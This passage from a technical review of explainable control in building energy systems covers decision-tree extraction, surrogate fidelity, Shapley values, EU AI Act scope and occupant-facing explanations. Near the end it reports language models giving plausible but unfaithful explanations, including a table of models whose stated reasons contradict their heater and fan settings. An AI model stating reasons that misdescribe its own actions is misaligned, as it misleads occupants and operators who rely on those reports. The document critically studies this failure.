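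If a post hoc explanation is wrong, the engineer approves behaviour that the network does not have. A decision tree that runs the building avoids this problem because the engineer inspects the controller itself, but the tree may control the building badly.

### Extracting a decision tree

*Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (An, Ding and Du, 2024) extracted a decision tree from a heating and cooling controller. The original controller was a planner rather than a neural policy. It used a learned model that predicted the room temperature 15 minutes ahead to test 1,000 random sequences of setpoints, then applied the first setpoint of the best sequence. The random sampling made its decisions erratic. At one moment of a simulated day, in identical weather, its chances of choosing 15 °C and 22 °C were each above 10 per cent.

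The first step is to sample states. The planner had six inputs: room temperature, outdoor temperature, humidity, wind, sunlight and the number of people present. Dividing five of them into 20 levels each gives 3.2 million combinations, and at half a second per decision the planner would need 444 hours to cover them once. An and colleagues instead drew states from the building's past records and added random noise of 1 per cent of each reading's usual spread, so an outdoor temperature that typically varies by 8 °C shifted by about 0.08 °C. This saves time, but the samples stay close to ordinary weather, so the tree has little information about a record cold spell, when an engineer would most want to know what it does.

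The second step is to query the original controller. Because the planner was random, the researchers ran it repeatedly on each state and recorded the setpoint it chose most often. A neural policy that always gives the same output for a given state needs only one query per state.

The third step is to fit the tree. The standard method, called CART, tries every input and threshold and keeps the question that sorts the setpoints into the most uniform groups. A common measure of how mixed a group is, the Gini impurity, is

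$$G = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

where $p_k$ is the share of states in the group with setpoint $k$. As an example, suppose that the planner chose 21 °C in six of ten sampled states and 17 °C in the other four, which gives an impurity of 0.48. The question "is anyone home?" splits them into five occupied states, all with 21 °C, and five empty ones, of which four have 17 °C. The impurities are 0 and 0.32, or 0.16 on average. If "is it below freezing?" leaves three of one kind and two of the other in each group, the average stays at 0.48. CART asks about occupancy first, then repeats the search within each group.

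The fourth step is to verify the tree and correct it. The answers on the path to each endpoint, or leaf, define the "box" of states it applies to. Suppose a leaf applies when the room is at or below 19.4 °C, the outdoor temperature is at or below 3 °C and someone is present, and it sets the heating to 18 °C. The winter comfort range was 20 to 23.5 °C, so every room in this box is too cold, yet a setpoint of 18 °C would leave many of them unheated. An and colleagues required the setpoint to be above the room temperature whenever a room is too cold, and below it whenever a room is too warm. Their program checks each leaf and changes the setpoint of any that fails to the middle of the comfort range, here 21.75 °C. This is simpler than checking a neural network, for which Ziadi and colleagues needed a chain of assumptions about the building to try to prove something similar.

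However, the published algorithm tests a leaf only if its whole box lies outside the comfort range. A leaf for rooms between 19.5 and 20.5 °C with a setpoint of 19 °C would not be tested, although a room at 19.6 °C would get no heat. An engineer can fix this by splitting such leaves at 20 °C before running the check. The rule also ignores occupancy. Letting an empty building stay cold may be sensible, so someone should review each correction before accepting it.

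### What the tree achieved

An and colleagues tested the trees in a simulated five-zone, 463 m² building over one January, using weather from two US cities. They compared the trees with the building's default rules and with CLUE, an earlier planner that An had helped develop.

| | Pittsburgh | Tucson |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly saving over the default rules, tree | 149.6 kWh | 71.8 kWh |
| Monthly saving over the default rules, CLUE | 129.6 kWh | 32.5 kWh |
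| Questions and leaves in the tree | 1,199 | 3,291 |
| Leaves corrected | 0 | 88 |
| Estimated chance of staying in the comfort range | 94.6% | 95.1% |

The study's main reported result is that the tree saved 68.4 per cent more energy than CLUE. This figure compares savings rather than energy use, and is roughly the average of a 15 per cent advantage in Pittsburgh and a 121 per cent advantage in Tucson. Across both cities, the tree saved a total of 221.4 kWh and CLUE saved 162.1 kWh, a difference of 37 per cent. An and colleagues also report that comfort improved by an average of 14.8 per cent.

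All 88 corrections in Tucson concerned rooms that were too cold. Without them, about one in 19 leaves of the decision tree would have failed to call for heat in such a room, and average energy or comfort figures would not have identified those leaves.

The figures of about 95 per cent need more care. They estimate how often a room that starts within the comfort range is still there one step later, according to the learned temperature model. An and colleagues argue that checking one step is equivalent to checking many. That is true if every state passes, since no sequence of steps could then leave the range. It is not true at 95 per cent. If each quarter-hour carried an independent 5 per cent risk, the chance of getting through an eight-hour working day without a violation would be

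$$0.95^{32} \approx 0.19$$

Violations in a real building cluster, so the true figure could be much higher, but the study does not report it. The firm guarantee covers only the direction of the setpoint, not whether the heating is strong enough to warm the room.

A single decision in the 3,291-node tree is easy to trace, since even the longest path may have little more than a dozen questions if the tree is well balanced. But nobody could review all 1,646 leaves by eye. The tree may not have needed to be so large, because performance stopped improving after about 100 sampled decisions, and a tree fitted to 100 decisions can have at most 100 leaves. The researchers put no limit on depth, but an operator who wants to print the policy and debate it could set one and measure how it affects performance.

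### A surrogate tree for a battery

A tree can also serve as a surrogate, a simplified copy that describes the network while the network remains the controller. In *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*, Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted surrogates to neural policies for an office building on a research campus. The policies controlled a battery connected to solar panels, not heating, lights or blinds. The researchers judged the explanations by their own knowledge of the field and did not test them on users.

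The best policy, trained with an actor-critic algorithm called A2C, could charge or discharge the battery at any current up to 60 amperes. The surrogate tree had only three actions (charge, discharge or do nothing) and at most five splits on any path, so it had no more than 32 leaves. If the battery was more than 90 per cent full, the first split led to discharging. Otherwise the action depended mainly on the battery's power, the current price, the price forecast for half an hour later, and humidity.

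An engineer can see from this that the rule about a full battery and the use of prices are sensible, but that the use of humidity is odd enough to investigate. Humidity could be a proxy for cloud cover, or its use could be an accident of the three summer months of data.

The surrogate also depended on the data used to fit it. When the researchers ran the same A2C policy on a simulated building, without retraining it, and fitted a new tree to its actions, the new tree relied mainly on the battery's charge and the solar output. A surrogate therefore describes a policy only over the states in its data, so an engineer who fits one to summer records should not use it to approve the policy for winter.

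### Feature removal

Butt and colleagues also tested which inputs mattered by leaving one out, training the policy again and comparing the profit. The table gives the results in euros for A2C and proximal policy optimization (PPO), relative to the existing battery controls.

| Input left out | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 568 | 223 |
| Battery charge | −294 | −368 |
| Solar output | 357 | 62 |
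| Demand | 591 | 436 |
| Price | 31 | 310 |
| Price forecast | 332 | 212 |
| Demand forecast | 430 | −9,237 |
| Humidity | 33 | 342 |

Both algorithms did badly without the battery's charge level. This is believable because a controller without this input will keep attempting impossible actions, such as charging a full battery. The other rows are hard to interpret. Removing the price nearly eliminated A2C's profit but increased PPO's, and removing humidity did the same. Each figure is a single total, with no indication of how much it would vary between training runs. A different random starting point alone can change a policy considerably, as in the heating study by Liebeskind and colleagues, so several of these differences could be due to chance. At least five training runs per row would help show whether they are.

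Even with more runs, the method measures how well a new policy can do without this input. It does not show how much the installed policy uses the input, because it does not test that policy. To find that out, an engineer can hold the installed policy fixed and change one reading at a time, as the team behind the commercial cooling trials did with its prediction networks.

### Shapley values

Shapley values divide a single output among the inputs that produced it. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 for sharing the gains of a group among its members. Zhang and Chen (2024), in *Large Language Model-Based Interpretable Machine Learning Control in Building Energy Systems*, applied them to the predictions behind a precooling controller in a virtual building and had a language model put the results into words. The value for input $i$ is

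$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in $S$ are known. The bracketed term is the change in output when input $i$ joins the group. The fraction weights the groups so that every order in which the inputs could join counts equally.

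Suppose that a policy in the example house sets the living room to 20.8 °C, and an engineer wants to know how much of this is due to the price and how much to someone being at home. With neither input known the setpoint is 20.0 °C. With only the price known it is 19.4 °C, with only occupancy known it is 21.0 °C, and with both it is 20.8 °C. There are two possible orders:

| Order | Change due to price | Change due to occupancy |
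|---|---|---|
| Price first | 19.4 − 20.0 = −0.6 | 20.8 − 19.4 = +1.4 |
| Occupancy first | 20.8 − 21.0 = −0.2 | 21.0 − 20.0 = +1.0 |
| Average | −0.4 | +1.2 |

Price therefore contributes −0.4 °C and occupancy +1.2 °C. Together they add up to 0.8 °C, exactly the difference between 20.0 and 20.8 °C. A large part of the method's appeal is that the contributions add up in this way.

The policy gives less weight to cost when it has the information that someone is home. The price then lowers the setpoint by only 0.2 °C, compared with 0.6 °C otherwise. The average contribution of −0.4 °C hides this difference, which the engineer would probably want to know about.

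The sum gets longer with more inputs, and a heating policy with 27 of them, like those of Liebeskind and colleagues, has about 134 million groups, so software estimates the values from a sample. Butt and colleagues rejected the method for reinforcement learning, arguing that the values are unstable and that each of a policy's actions affects the next. The second point is a real limitation. Shapley values can show that the price lowered the setpoint at 15:00, but not that the change was preparation for 17:00. They may still be useful for checking which readings influenced a single output.

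### How correlated inputs mislead

A network needs a full set of readings, so it cannot run with the price left unknown. The software has to fill in the missing value, usually by trying many values from past records and averaging the results. The answer can depend heavily on the method it uses.

In the example house, electricity is expensive only from 17:00 to 20:00. Suppose the policy lowers the setpoint from 20.0 to 19.4 °C when the price is high and does not respond to the time of day. The high price applies for an eighth of the day, so the average setpoint is 19.925 °C, and the setpoint at 18:00 is 0.525 °C below that average. This difference is what has to be explained.

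One way to fill in a missing price is to draw it from any time of day. This attributes the whole −0.525 °C to price and none to the clock, which correctly describes the policy. But it also gives the network combinations of inputs that never occurred in training, such as a peak price at 03:00, and a real network may react to them strangely.

The other way is to draw only prices that fit the known readings. The price is always high at 18:00, so knowing the time is enough to know that the price is high. Price and clock then get −0.26 °C each, and the engineer wrongly concludes that the policy follows the time of day.

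If the electricity company moves the peak price to 07:00, a policy that responds to the price will adapt, but one that has learned the hour of the old peak will keep cooling the house at 17:00 for no reason. An engineer cannot tell the two apart from past records, because they behave identically on every recorded day. The engineer has to give the policy a high price at 07:00 and an ordinary one at 18:00, then check the setpoints it chooses.

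Correlation between inputs distorts feature removal in the opposite direction. If a phone signal and a motion sensor both reveal whether anyone is home, a new policy trained without one can use the other, so both look unimportant. This may explain why the A2C battery policy earned slightly more without current demand as an input. It still had demand forecasts for the next hour, starting 15 minutes ahead, which probably contained much the same information. Butt and colleagues instead suggest that demand does not matter because the building has to meet it anyway.

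### What 95 per cent fidelity leaves out

Fidelity is how often a surrogate agrees with the policy it describes. A controller that decides every 15 minutes makes 96 decisions a day, so a surrogate with 95 per cent fidelity is wrong about nearly five of them, or about 34 a week.

The surrogate's errors may cluster at the steps where the policy changes the setpoint. Suppose that the policy leaves the setpoint unchanged at 91 of the 96 steps and changes it at the other five, one of which starts the heating at 15:00. A surrogate that always predicts "no change" agrees with the policy 94.8 per cent of the time but misses every action an occupant might ask about. Some of the personal comfort models looked accurate for the same reason.

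Butt and colleagues did not know the rules of the existing controls for a battery in Karlsruhe, so they fitted a decision tree to the recorded actions. The tree always either charged or discharged the battery. They conclude from this that the battery was never idle during the period, but elsewhere in the study they describe it as idle at night. When they ran the tree as a controller, it lost €1,420 compared with the controls it was supposed to imitate.

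Engineers should therefore measure agreement separately for the decisions that matter: setpoint changes and decisions made during peak-price hours, in rooms near the comfort limits or on days with unusual routines. If a surrogate agrees with the policy in all of 300 randomly chosen states of one such kind, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate for that kind is below about 1 per cent. Letting the surrogate run a simulated building by itself also helps, because it can reveal errors that build up over time, which counting agreements on recorded states does not. For example, a small error at noon changes the temperature at 13:00, and the surrogate may then reach states that were not in its data.

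### Does a readable policy perform worse?

In *Why Reinforcement Learning in Energy Systems Needs Explanations*, Butt and Schäfer (2024) repeat a common view that transparent models often perform worse than black boxes. The two tree studies seem to have opposite results on this point.

| | An and colleagues | Butt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled equipment | Heating and cooling | Battery |
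| Original controller | Planner with a learned model | Neural policy |
| Limit on the tree | None | Five questions per path |
| Tree's actions | Whole-degree setpoints | Charge, discharge, do nothing |
| Result | 37% more energy saved than CLUE | €29 profit, against €568 for the network |

The tree in the heating study probably did well because, in the second step, the researchers took the planner's most frequent choice, which removed its randomness. A planner that ran several times before each action and used its most frequent choice might have saved just as much, though it would have needed far more computing time. The result shows that a tree can match or beat a good controller, but not that readability improves control.

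The battery tree kept only about 5 per cent of the network's profit. Part of this loss arose because the network could choose between a gentle and a strong current, and the tree could not. A fairer test would train a second network with the tree's three actions. The gap between that network and the tree would show how much profit was lost by using a tree rather than by restricting the actions. Butt and colleagues point out that even this tree earned slightly more than the existing controls, so an owner who insists on a readable policy could use it. However, the lead is €29 over a test set equivalent to about 19 days, which is too small to rely on.

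Interpretability therefore does not always reduce performance, at least in simulation, and any loss in a given building should be measured. A reasonable procedure is to extract trees of several sizes, run each against the network on the same simulated year, and plot energy and discomfort against the number of leaves. If a 60-leaf tree comes within a percentage point or two of the network, most operators should prefer the tree. Neither study ran a tree in an occupied building, so there is no field evidence on how long any advantage of the tree would last.

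### Checks before and after release

Before release, the engineer should check the version that will run the building, including its safety layer. If the safety layer often changes the policy's commands, as the limit on the hotel valves can, a surrogate of the policy alone will describe actions that the equipment never takes. It is better to fit the surrogate to the commands that reach the equipment and to record separately how often the safety layer changes a command.

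If a policy keeps learning after release, its explanation goes out of date. The hotel system retrains every night, so a surrogate extracted on Monday may be wrong by Tuesday morning. The engineer can run the surrogate alongside the policy, log each disagreement and extract a new tree when disagreements become frequent. An alarm should also go off when the readings leave the range of the sampled states, because the surrogate's fidelity there is unknown.

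A useful way to compare the old and new trees is to run both on the same few thousand states and list those where the setpoints differ by more than half a degree. Comparing the trees by eye is not a good test, because a small change in the data can put a different question at the top and rearrange everything below it, even if the setpoints hardly change.

A tree that controls the building directly needs fewer of these checks, since it does not change until somebody replaces it. The operator can also correct a single leaf, which is impossible with a single weight in a network. The program that checks the leaves should run again after any edit.

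### Whether EU law requires an explanation

The EU's AI Act does not yet require transparency for critical infrastructure, although Butt and colleagues write that it already does. Most building controllers will fall outside the requirement anyway. The Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in the supply of heating. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, those duties apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Late technical standards are one reason for the postponement, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

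The amendment also changed the definition of a safety component. The new definition, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers components that are meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure would endanger them. It excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, automation or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. It would normally exclude a policy that adjusts setpoints to save energy if frost protection and boiler cut-outs are separate. A thermostat also does not become high-risk merely because its radio needs outside approval.

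For heating supply, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) further limit the category to operators that a member state has officially identified as critical, which would rule out an ordinary home or office. A district-heating company using AI to prevent dangerous pressure in its pipes could well be covered. The guidelines are not binding, and EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the planned date for the final version.

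Controllers that use body sensors need a separate check. The draft treats a smartwatch that infers its wearer's mood from heart rate as high-risk, but not systems that detect physical states such as fatigue. Feeling cold is presumably a physical state, but "satisfaction" is on the Act's list of emotions, so a maker should be careful about claiming that its wristband detects satisfied occupants.

The EU AI Act would give occupants little right to an explanation even if their heating system were classed as high-risk. Its transparency duty is mainly to the organisation that operates the system. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions but excludes critical infrastructure, and the 2026 amendment did not change that article. For now, an occupant who wants to know why the heat pump is running at 15:00 depends on what the maker has chosen to display.

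## Explaining a single action to occupants

A maker that does display reasons has to produce the right one for each action. Suppose the living-room blind in the example house closes at 14:00 on a bright day in May, while an occupant is enjoying the view. A deep Q-network controls the blind and estimates a value for each position. To explain the action, software has to predict whether the action will surprise anyone, find the readings that led to it and check them against the policy. It then has to choose a form for the reason and word the reason so that the occupant can change the outcome.

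### Spotting a surprise

Software can detect that a person is in the room and that the action is unusual, though no sensor detects that someone is enjoying a view. If the blind stayed up at this hour on 27 of the last 30 afternoons when someone was home, it closed on only one in ten. A designer might flag any visible action in an occupied room that happens less than one time in five. This rule misses some surprises, since a blind that closes every day at 14:00 will still puzzle a visitor, so people also need a way to ask why.

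The software should also check whether the policy moved the blind, because another occupant may have closed it from a phone, or the safety layer may have changed the policy's command.

### How SmartEx finds the rule behind an action

If a written rule had closed the blind, software could find the reason by searching a log. Sadeghi, Herbold and colleagues (2024), in *SmartEx*, describe a program that does this for homes and offices that run on if-then rules. In their example, an office television mutes itself while Alice is playing music at lunch. When someone asks why, SmartEx takes these steps:

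1. It reads the log backwards from the moment of the question, over a set number of minutes.
2. It lists every rule that has muting the television among its actions.
3. It keeps the rule whose other actions all happened at the same moment and whose conditions held at the time.
4. It returns that rule with its conditions and actions, or nothing if no rule fits.

Here it finds a rule, written by Alice's colleague Bob, that mutes the television during meetings in nearby rooms. The search assumes that no two rules duplicate or contradict each other.

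SmartEx then selects how much to disclose. The full version gives the rule, its author and the facts that triggered it. Shorter versions give only the facts, only the rule, or only a statement that someone's rule was responsible. The program narrows the choice by what the person is doing, how often they have met the same event in the past three months, their technical knowledge and their role. It skips any criterion that would leave no version, then chooses the most detailed one that remains.

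Bob knows the rule, so he learns only that the television is on and a meeting is under way in Room 1. Alice gets the full explanation. Dana, a visitor, learns only that Bob set up a rule and that it has just fired. This protects the office's privacy, but she can't predict when the television will mute again.

Sadeghi and colleagues showed that the program works in their laboratory, but they did not test its explanations on users. Some of its choices are debatable, such as giving the shortest explanation to anyone on a break who asks about the same event for a third time. A person who is still asking may not have understood the first two answers.

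### Why a neural policy needs tests instead

The log of a deep policy contains readings and commands but no rule that connects them, and no such rule can be read from the network's weights. SmartEx's search would work on a controller that runs as a decision tree, because the path to a leaf is a rule. Explaining a network's action requires testing the policy or, if the controller makes forecasts, using those. The part of SmartEx that tailors the explanation to the person can be used with a network unchanged.

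The simplest test changes one reading at a time in a copy of the 14:00 data and runs the policy again without moving the blind. A useful number to watch is the margin between the network's estimated values for the two positions:

$$m = Q(s,\text{down}) - Q(s,\text{up})$$

The blind goes down when $m$ is positive. Suppose the tests give these results:

| Reading changed | Actual value | Test value | Margin | Blind |
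|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.30 | Down |
| Sunlight | 650 W/m² | 300 W/m² | −0.25 | Up |
| Room temperature | 24.6 °C | 23.0 °C | −0.05 | Up |
| Upper comfort limit | 26 °C | 27 °C | −0.08 | Up |
| Someone at home | Yes | No | 0.45 | Down |
| Electricity price | €0.20 | €0.40 | 0.34 | Down |

A change in the sunlight, the room temperature or the comfort limit would have kept the blind up. The price made little difference. The margin in favour of lowering the blind is larger for an empty room, so the occupant's presence counted towards leaving it up, but not enough. Shapley values could divide the margin among the readings, but they would not show which change would reverse the decision.

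These results apply to one moment, but an occupant who reads that the blind closed because of strong sun will expect it to stay up on duller afternoons. The software should test that expectation too. If the policy leaves the blind up on 47 of 50 recorded afternoons that were similar apart from weaker sun, the reason helps the occupant predict what the blind will do. If it does so on only 30, the reason is still true of today but will often mislead the occupant about other days.

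### Causal, counterfactual and goal-based versions

The same action allows at least three honest explanations, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Form | Wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | "The blind closed because the sun is strong and the room is already 24.6 °C." | The policy leaves the blind up when the sun is weaker or the room is cooler |
| Counterfactual | "The blind would have stayed up if your upper temperature limit had been 27 °C." | The policy leaves the blind up when only the limit changes |
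| Goal-based | "The blind closed to keep the room below 26 °C this afternoon." | A forecast shows the room passing 26 °C with the blind up but not with it down |

A goal-based explanation, such as "the blind closed to prevent overheating", is the easiest kind to get wrong. The policy may have learned to close the blind in any strong sun, whether or not the room would overheat. A model of the house might forecast 26.8 °C at 16:00 with the blind up and 25.4 °C with it down, but that would fit the explanation in either case. The software can check by testing the policy on sunny afternoons when the room would stay cool even with the blind up. If the blind still closes, preventing overheating is not the whole reason.

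Counterfactual explanations raise a different problem, because many of them are true at once. The blind would also have stayed up in weaker sun, but nobody can control the sun. *From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) extends SmartEx to choose among counterfactuals in rule-based buildings. The program compares what happened with what the user expected, which the paper calls the foil. It gives priority to changes the user can make and rejects any explanation that needs more than three changes. It then ranks the rest by the number of changes, how recently each changed condition last held, the side effects on other devices, and how unusual the conditions are.

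Their own example shows why the result needs checking. Alice enters her living room in the evening and finds the lamp on, although she wanted the room dark. The program's explanation is that the lamp would have been off if the room had been empty, which doesn't help someone who wants to sit there. The explanation is also false under the example's rules. Two active rules, with priorities 4 and 2, turn the lamp on, and the rule that turns it off in an empty room has priority 3. One of the two outranks the empty-room rule whether high or low numbers take precedence, so the lamp would stay on. Running the rules on the changed situation would have revealed the mistake, and the same check works on a neural policy.

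A good message about the blind might give both the goal and the main cause: "The blind closed to keep the room below 26 °C. With it up, the sun would bring the room to about 27 °C by 16:00." Below the message, the display could show two buttons, "Keep it up today" and "Allow 27 °C today". The occupant can then weigh the view against a warmer room.

The second button is risky. With a limit of 27 °C, the margin is only −0.08, so the policy might close the blind again at 14:15, when the room is slightly warmer. The software should simulate the rest of the afternoon before offering that button. The first button is safer because it holds the blind up whatever the policy's output. It also lets the occupant tell the controller that the view matters today, which no sensor measures.

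### The 2025 comparison of causal and counterfactual wording

Trapp and colleagues also tested which form of explanation people prefer. They recruited 17 participants through personal contacts and showed each six puzzling scenes in a home or office, using slides with sounds and pictures. In one scene, blinds came only halfway down. For every scene, participants ranked three options on slips of paper: a causal explanation, a counterfactual one and no explanation. The researchers told them that all the explanations were correct.

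Neither form won clearly across the 102 rankings. Causal explanations came first slightly more often but also came last more often than counterfactual ones, and "no explanation" was generally the least popular choice. At the end, participants rated both forms for language and content:

| Average rating | Causal | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity of language | 4.24 | 2.94 |
| Usefulness of content | 3.53 | 3.65 |

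The language gap is large, but the content gap totals only two rating points across the 17 participants, so one or two of them could have reversed it.

Some of the language gap probably comes from the template that produced the sentences. The counterfactual explanation for the blinds was that they would have come all the way down "if the plant lights were not off". "If the plant lights had been on" would have avoided the double negative, and a test with better sentences might give a different result.

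Preferences also depended on the situation. Participants favoured causal explanations under time pressure and counterfactual ones when they wanted to change what had happened. Those who had said beforehand that they liked short answers and solutions chose counterfactuals more often, while those who liked longer answers and reasons more often chose causal explanations. These patterns are plausible, but the evidence is thin. The preference for causal explanations was strongest in the first two scenes, so if everyone saw the scenes in the same order, it may partly reflect unfamiliarity with counterfactual explanations.

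The researchers also report that people liked counterfactuals more when they could act on them, but their description of the scenes casts some doubt on this. They call the second scene's counterfactual actionable, although it depended on the time of day (a door would be open if it were not before 8:30). They say nobody could act on the fifth scene's, although it involved opening a door and a window to stop the air conditioning. If they used the same labels in the analysis, the result may not hold.

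The study gives modest support for explaining the blind's movement at 14:00 by first giving a simple reason and then telling the occupant something they can do.

### The FREEDOM heat-pump explanations

The British FREEDOM project studied explanations for a controller that decides when to heat, as in the January example. The controller ran hybrid heat pumps, which can switch between electricity and gas, in homes that shift their energy use away from periods of high demand. In *Explaining smart heating systems to discourage fiddling with optimized behavior*, Stumpf, Skrebe and colleagues (2018) first took 14 people through five imaginary situations and sketched a display with them on paper. Participants tended to step in when they were uncomfortable or the heating did something unexpected, but a suitable explanation could dissuade them. Many found complex graphs overwhelming.

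The researchers then listed seven decisions that might need explaining, such as preheating the house, and asked the system's engineers which data each one used. Their display showed a short text by default and a graph on request. For preheating, the text gave the target temperature, the time needed to reach it and the factors behind the decision: indoor and outdoor temperature, how well the home holds heat, and the user's settings. If electricity was cheap then, the text could include that too. Users who disagreed with the decision could press a button to open the heating schedule and change it.

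The fixed list of factors is accurate but does not identify the one that mattered. The house might be preheating early because it is unusually cold outside, but the text would be the same on a mild day. The one-at-a-time tests on the blind would help because they show which reading, if different, would have changed the decision.

In the main experiment, 60 people saw five simulated heating situations, two of which involved shifting demand. The four groups of 15 each received a text explanation, a graph, both or neither.

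| Measure | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|
| Understanding shown in participants' own written answers | Better, especially with text |
| Participants' rating of their own understanding | No significant difference |
| Trust in the system | No significant difference |

People who felt they understood the system trusted it more, but the correlation does not show which came first. Someone who already trusts the heating may feel that they understand it. With groups of 15, the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect on trust, so it does not rule out a small one.

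The best-supported finding is that a short text helps people correctly describe what the heating is doing. This matters because the occupant who cancels the 15:00 heating in January has misunderstood it. Participants often asked for more information, especially about cost, and a message about preheating could include the cost in a few words.

The title's aim of discouraging fiddling needs some care, because a message does harm if it also stops occupants from correcting the controller's mistakes.

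### When to explain and when to wait for a question

The FREEDOM display showed a text every time the system made a new decision, whereas SmartEx waits until someone asks by voice, scans a tag or opens a dashboard. Asking people which they prefer is not enough to decide between these approaches. Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Explanation Needs*, note that people tend to accept any explanation offered because it seems to have no downside. But in practice, unneeded explanations take attention and can add to stress.

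Deters and colleagues instead looked for signs that someone needs an explanation. They asked 66 people about recent times when software of any kind had confused them, and identified 17 signs in users' behaviour, 8 in system events and 14 in emotions or physical reactions. The right time to explain varied even for the same kind of sign. People wanted help immediately after some errors, but a first wrong password may be just a slip, so an explanation is better after several failed attempts. The findings rely on people's recollections, and the study did not test whether software could use the signs reliably.

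In a building, a comparable sign would be an occupant reversing the same action twice in an hour, since a single reversal may just express a preference.

Even a good detector of confusion will produce many unwanted messages if confusion is rare. Suppose the controller takes 100 noticeable actions in a month, and 3 of them puzzle someone. A detector that catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others sends about 12 messages, of which fewer than 3 are useful. It therefore seems sensible to make a reason available for every action but to send it unprompted only when waiting for the occupant to ask could cause problems. For the blind, a line on the wall display without an alert is enough, because the occupant can see it move and reopen it in a minute. Heating an apparently empty house at 15:00 justifies a message, because someone who cancels it by mistake will face a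 cold or expensive evening.

A policy that is still learning may have changed by the time an occupant asks about an action, so the software should keep a record of each action. The record should include the sensor readings, the command that reached the motor and the version of the policy that produced the command.

### Confidence in a correct answer

An explanation can change people's confidence in a system without changing how well it works. Das, Nishimura and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Explainable Activity Recognition for Smart Home Systems*, using a neural network that infers a resident's activity, such as cooking or sleeping, from motion, door and temperature sensors. They asked 144 online participants to imagine caring remotely for Pat, who has dementia. For each activity, participants compared and rated a bare label ("The activity is 'bathing'") and four explanations. Participants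 did not know that the network was right about every activity they saw.

Each explanation named the sensor events that had supposedly mattered most. Three established methods selected the events:

- **LIME** varies the readings slightly and fits a simple model to the network's answers.
- **Anchors** looks for a short if-then condition under which the network's answer almost always stays the same.
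- **SHAP** estimates Shapley values.

The researchers also wrote LIME+, which adds how long each event lasted.

Participants were more confident in the home's ability to track Pat after seeing SHAP and Anchors explanations than after seeing only the activity label. After LIME and LIME+ explanations, they were less likely than with the label alone to believe that the home had identified the activity correctly. One LIME explanation for "cooking" was based on a high reading from a thermostat near the kitchen, followed by a moderate reading from one near the bathroom.

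Das and colleagues attribute the doubts to confusing wording. The choice of evidence may matter at least as much. A bathroom thermostat is a strange reason to conclude that someone is cooking, even when the explanation is clearly worded, and LIME+ still lowered people's belief although it described the same sensors more fully.

The study also reports that people preferred explanations to the bare label in 84.3 per cent of cases. This preference is much weaker than it sounds, because participants chose one favourite from five statements, four of which were explanations, and choosing at random would have given 80 per cent.

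These results show that users' confidence is a poor measure of how good an explanation is. Participants lost confidence in correct answers and gained confidence in a network that was often wrong outside the study. In the researchers' own tests, the network recognised an average of 67 per cent of cases of each activity but only 38 per cent of meals, so a caregiver who trusted it to report whether Pat was eating would have been misled about most meals.

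The study also did not establish that the explanations that raised confidence were faithful to the network. The researchers counted an explanation as accurate if at least one of the sensors it named was near where the activity happens. By that standard, SHAP was accurate 92 per cent of the time and LIME 64 per cent. But a program that always named a sensor in the right room would score 100 per cent without examining the network. If the network did rely on the bathroom thermostat, an explanation that named it would be faithful, however odd it seemed, and people would be right to doubt the network.

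SHAP and Anchors are also hard to use on request because they are slow. On a desktop computer, each took about 12 minutes per explanation, while LIME took about 6 seconds. An occupant who has just lost the view will not wait 12 minutes, although smaller networks and newer hardware would shorten the wait. The six tests on the blind need only six runs of the policy.

### What language models add

A template can produce the message about the blind, but it cannot handle questions such as "Will it do that tomorrow?" or "What if I open the window?" Language models can interpret such questions, prompt the occupant for a missing detail and adapt the answer for a child or an engineer. They can also put numerical results into words, as in Zhang and Chen's precooling study.

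Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, reviewed 66 studies published up to March 2026. They classed none as ready for routine use, three as close to it and 63 as research only. Of the 15 studies on control, 12 used only simulation. One of the uses they consider worth trying is a language model that explains a separate controller to its operators but cannot override it. They warn of plausible but unfaithful explanations, which people without technical knowledge can hardly detect. One researcher made all the classifications, so the exact counts are less certain than the general picture.

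Some failures depend on how the question is worded. In *LLM-based Question-Answer Framework for Sensor-driven HVAC System Interaction*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested a version of LLaMA3-8B that turns questions into database queries, giving it 80 questions about a year of temperatures in three rooms. When the questions were in everyday language, such as "How hot is our room?", fewer than 40 per cent of the queries returned exactly the right data. The model did much better when the questions used the database's own names. It often wrote needlessly complex queries or failed to exclude missing readings.

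In their own system, JARVIS, a specially trained model plans the answer, fixed code builds the queries, a program does the calculations, and a general language model writes the reply. This division makes the numbers more reliable. But a database can show that the room was 24.6 °C when the blind closed without showing that the temperature was the reason. A language model with access only to the sensor data would have to guess the reason, and might well answer that the blind closed to prevent glare. That would be plausible for many blinds, but false for one whose policy has never received any information about glare.

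### Fluent reasons that contradict the action

A language model that controls the equipment itself can state a reason with every action. Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues (2026) tested five models in this role: Gemma-3 1B, Phi-4 Mini, Mistral 7B, Qwen-3 14B and GPT-4o. Each controlled a heater and a fan in a box about half a metre wide, following a changing target temperature for roughly six hours. Every minute, the model received the temperatures and returned its settings with a short explanation. Some of the explanations contradicted the settings or basic physics:

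| Model | Situation | Stated reason | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 3.2 °C too cold | More heat is needed, and the fan will raise the temperature | Heater off, fan on |
| Phi-4 Mini | Exactly at the target | No action is needed | Fan on |
| Phi-4 Mini | 5 °C too hot | More heating will reduce the temperature | Heater at full power |

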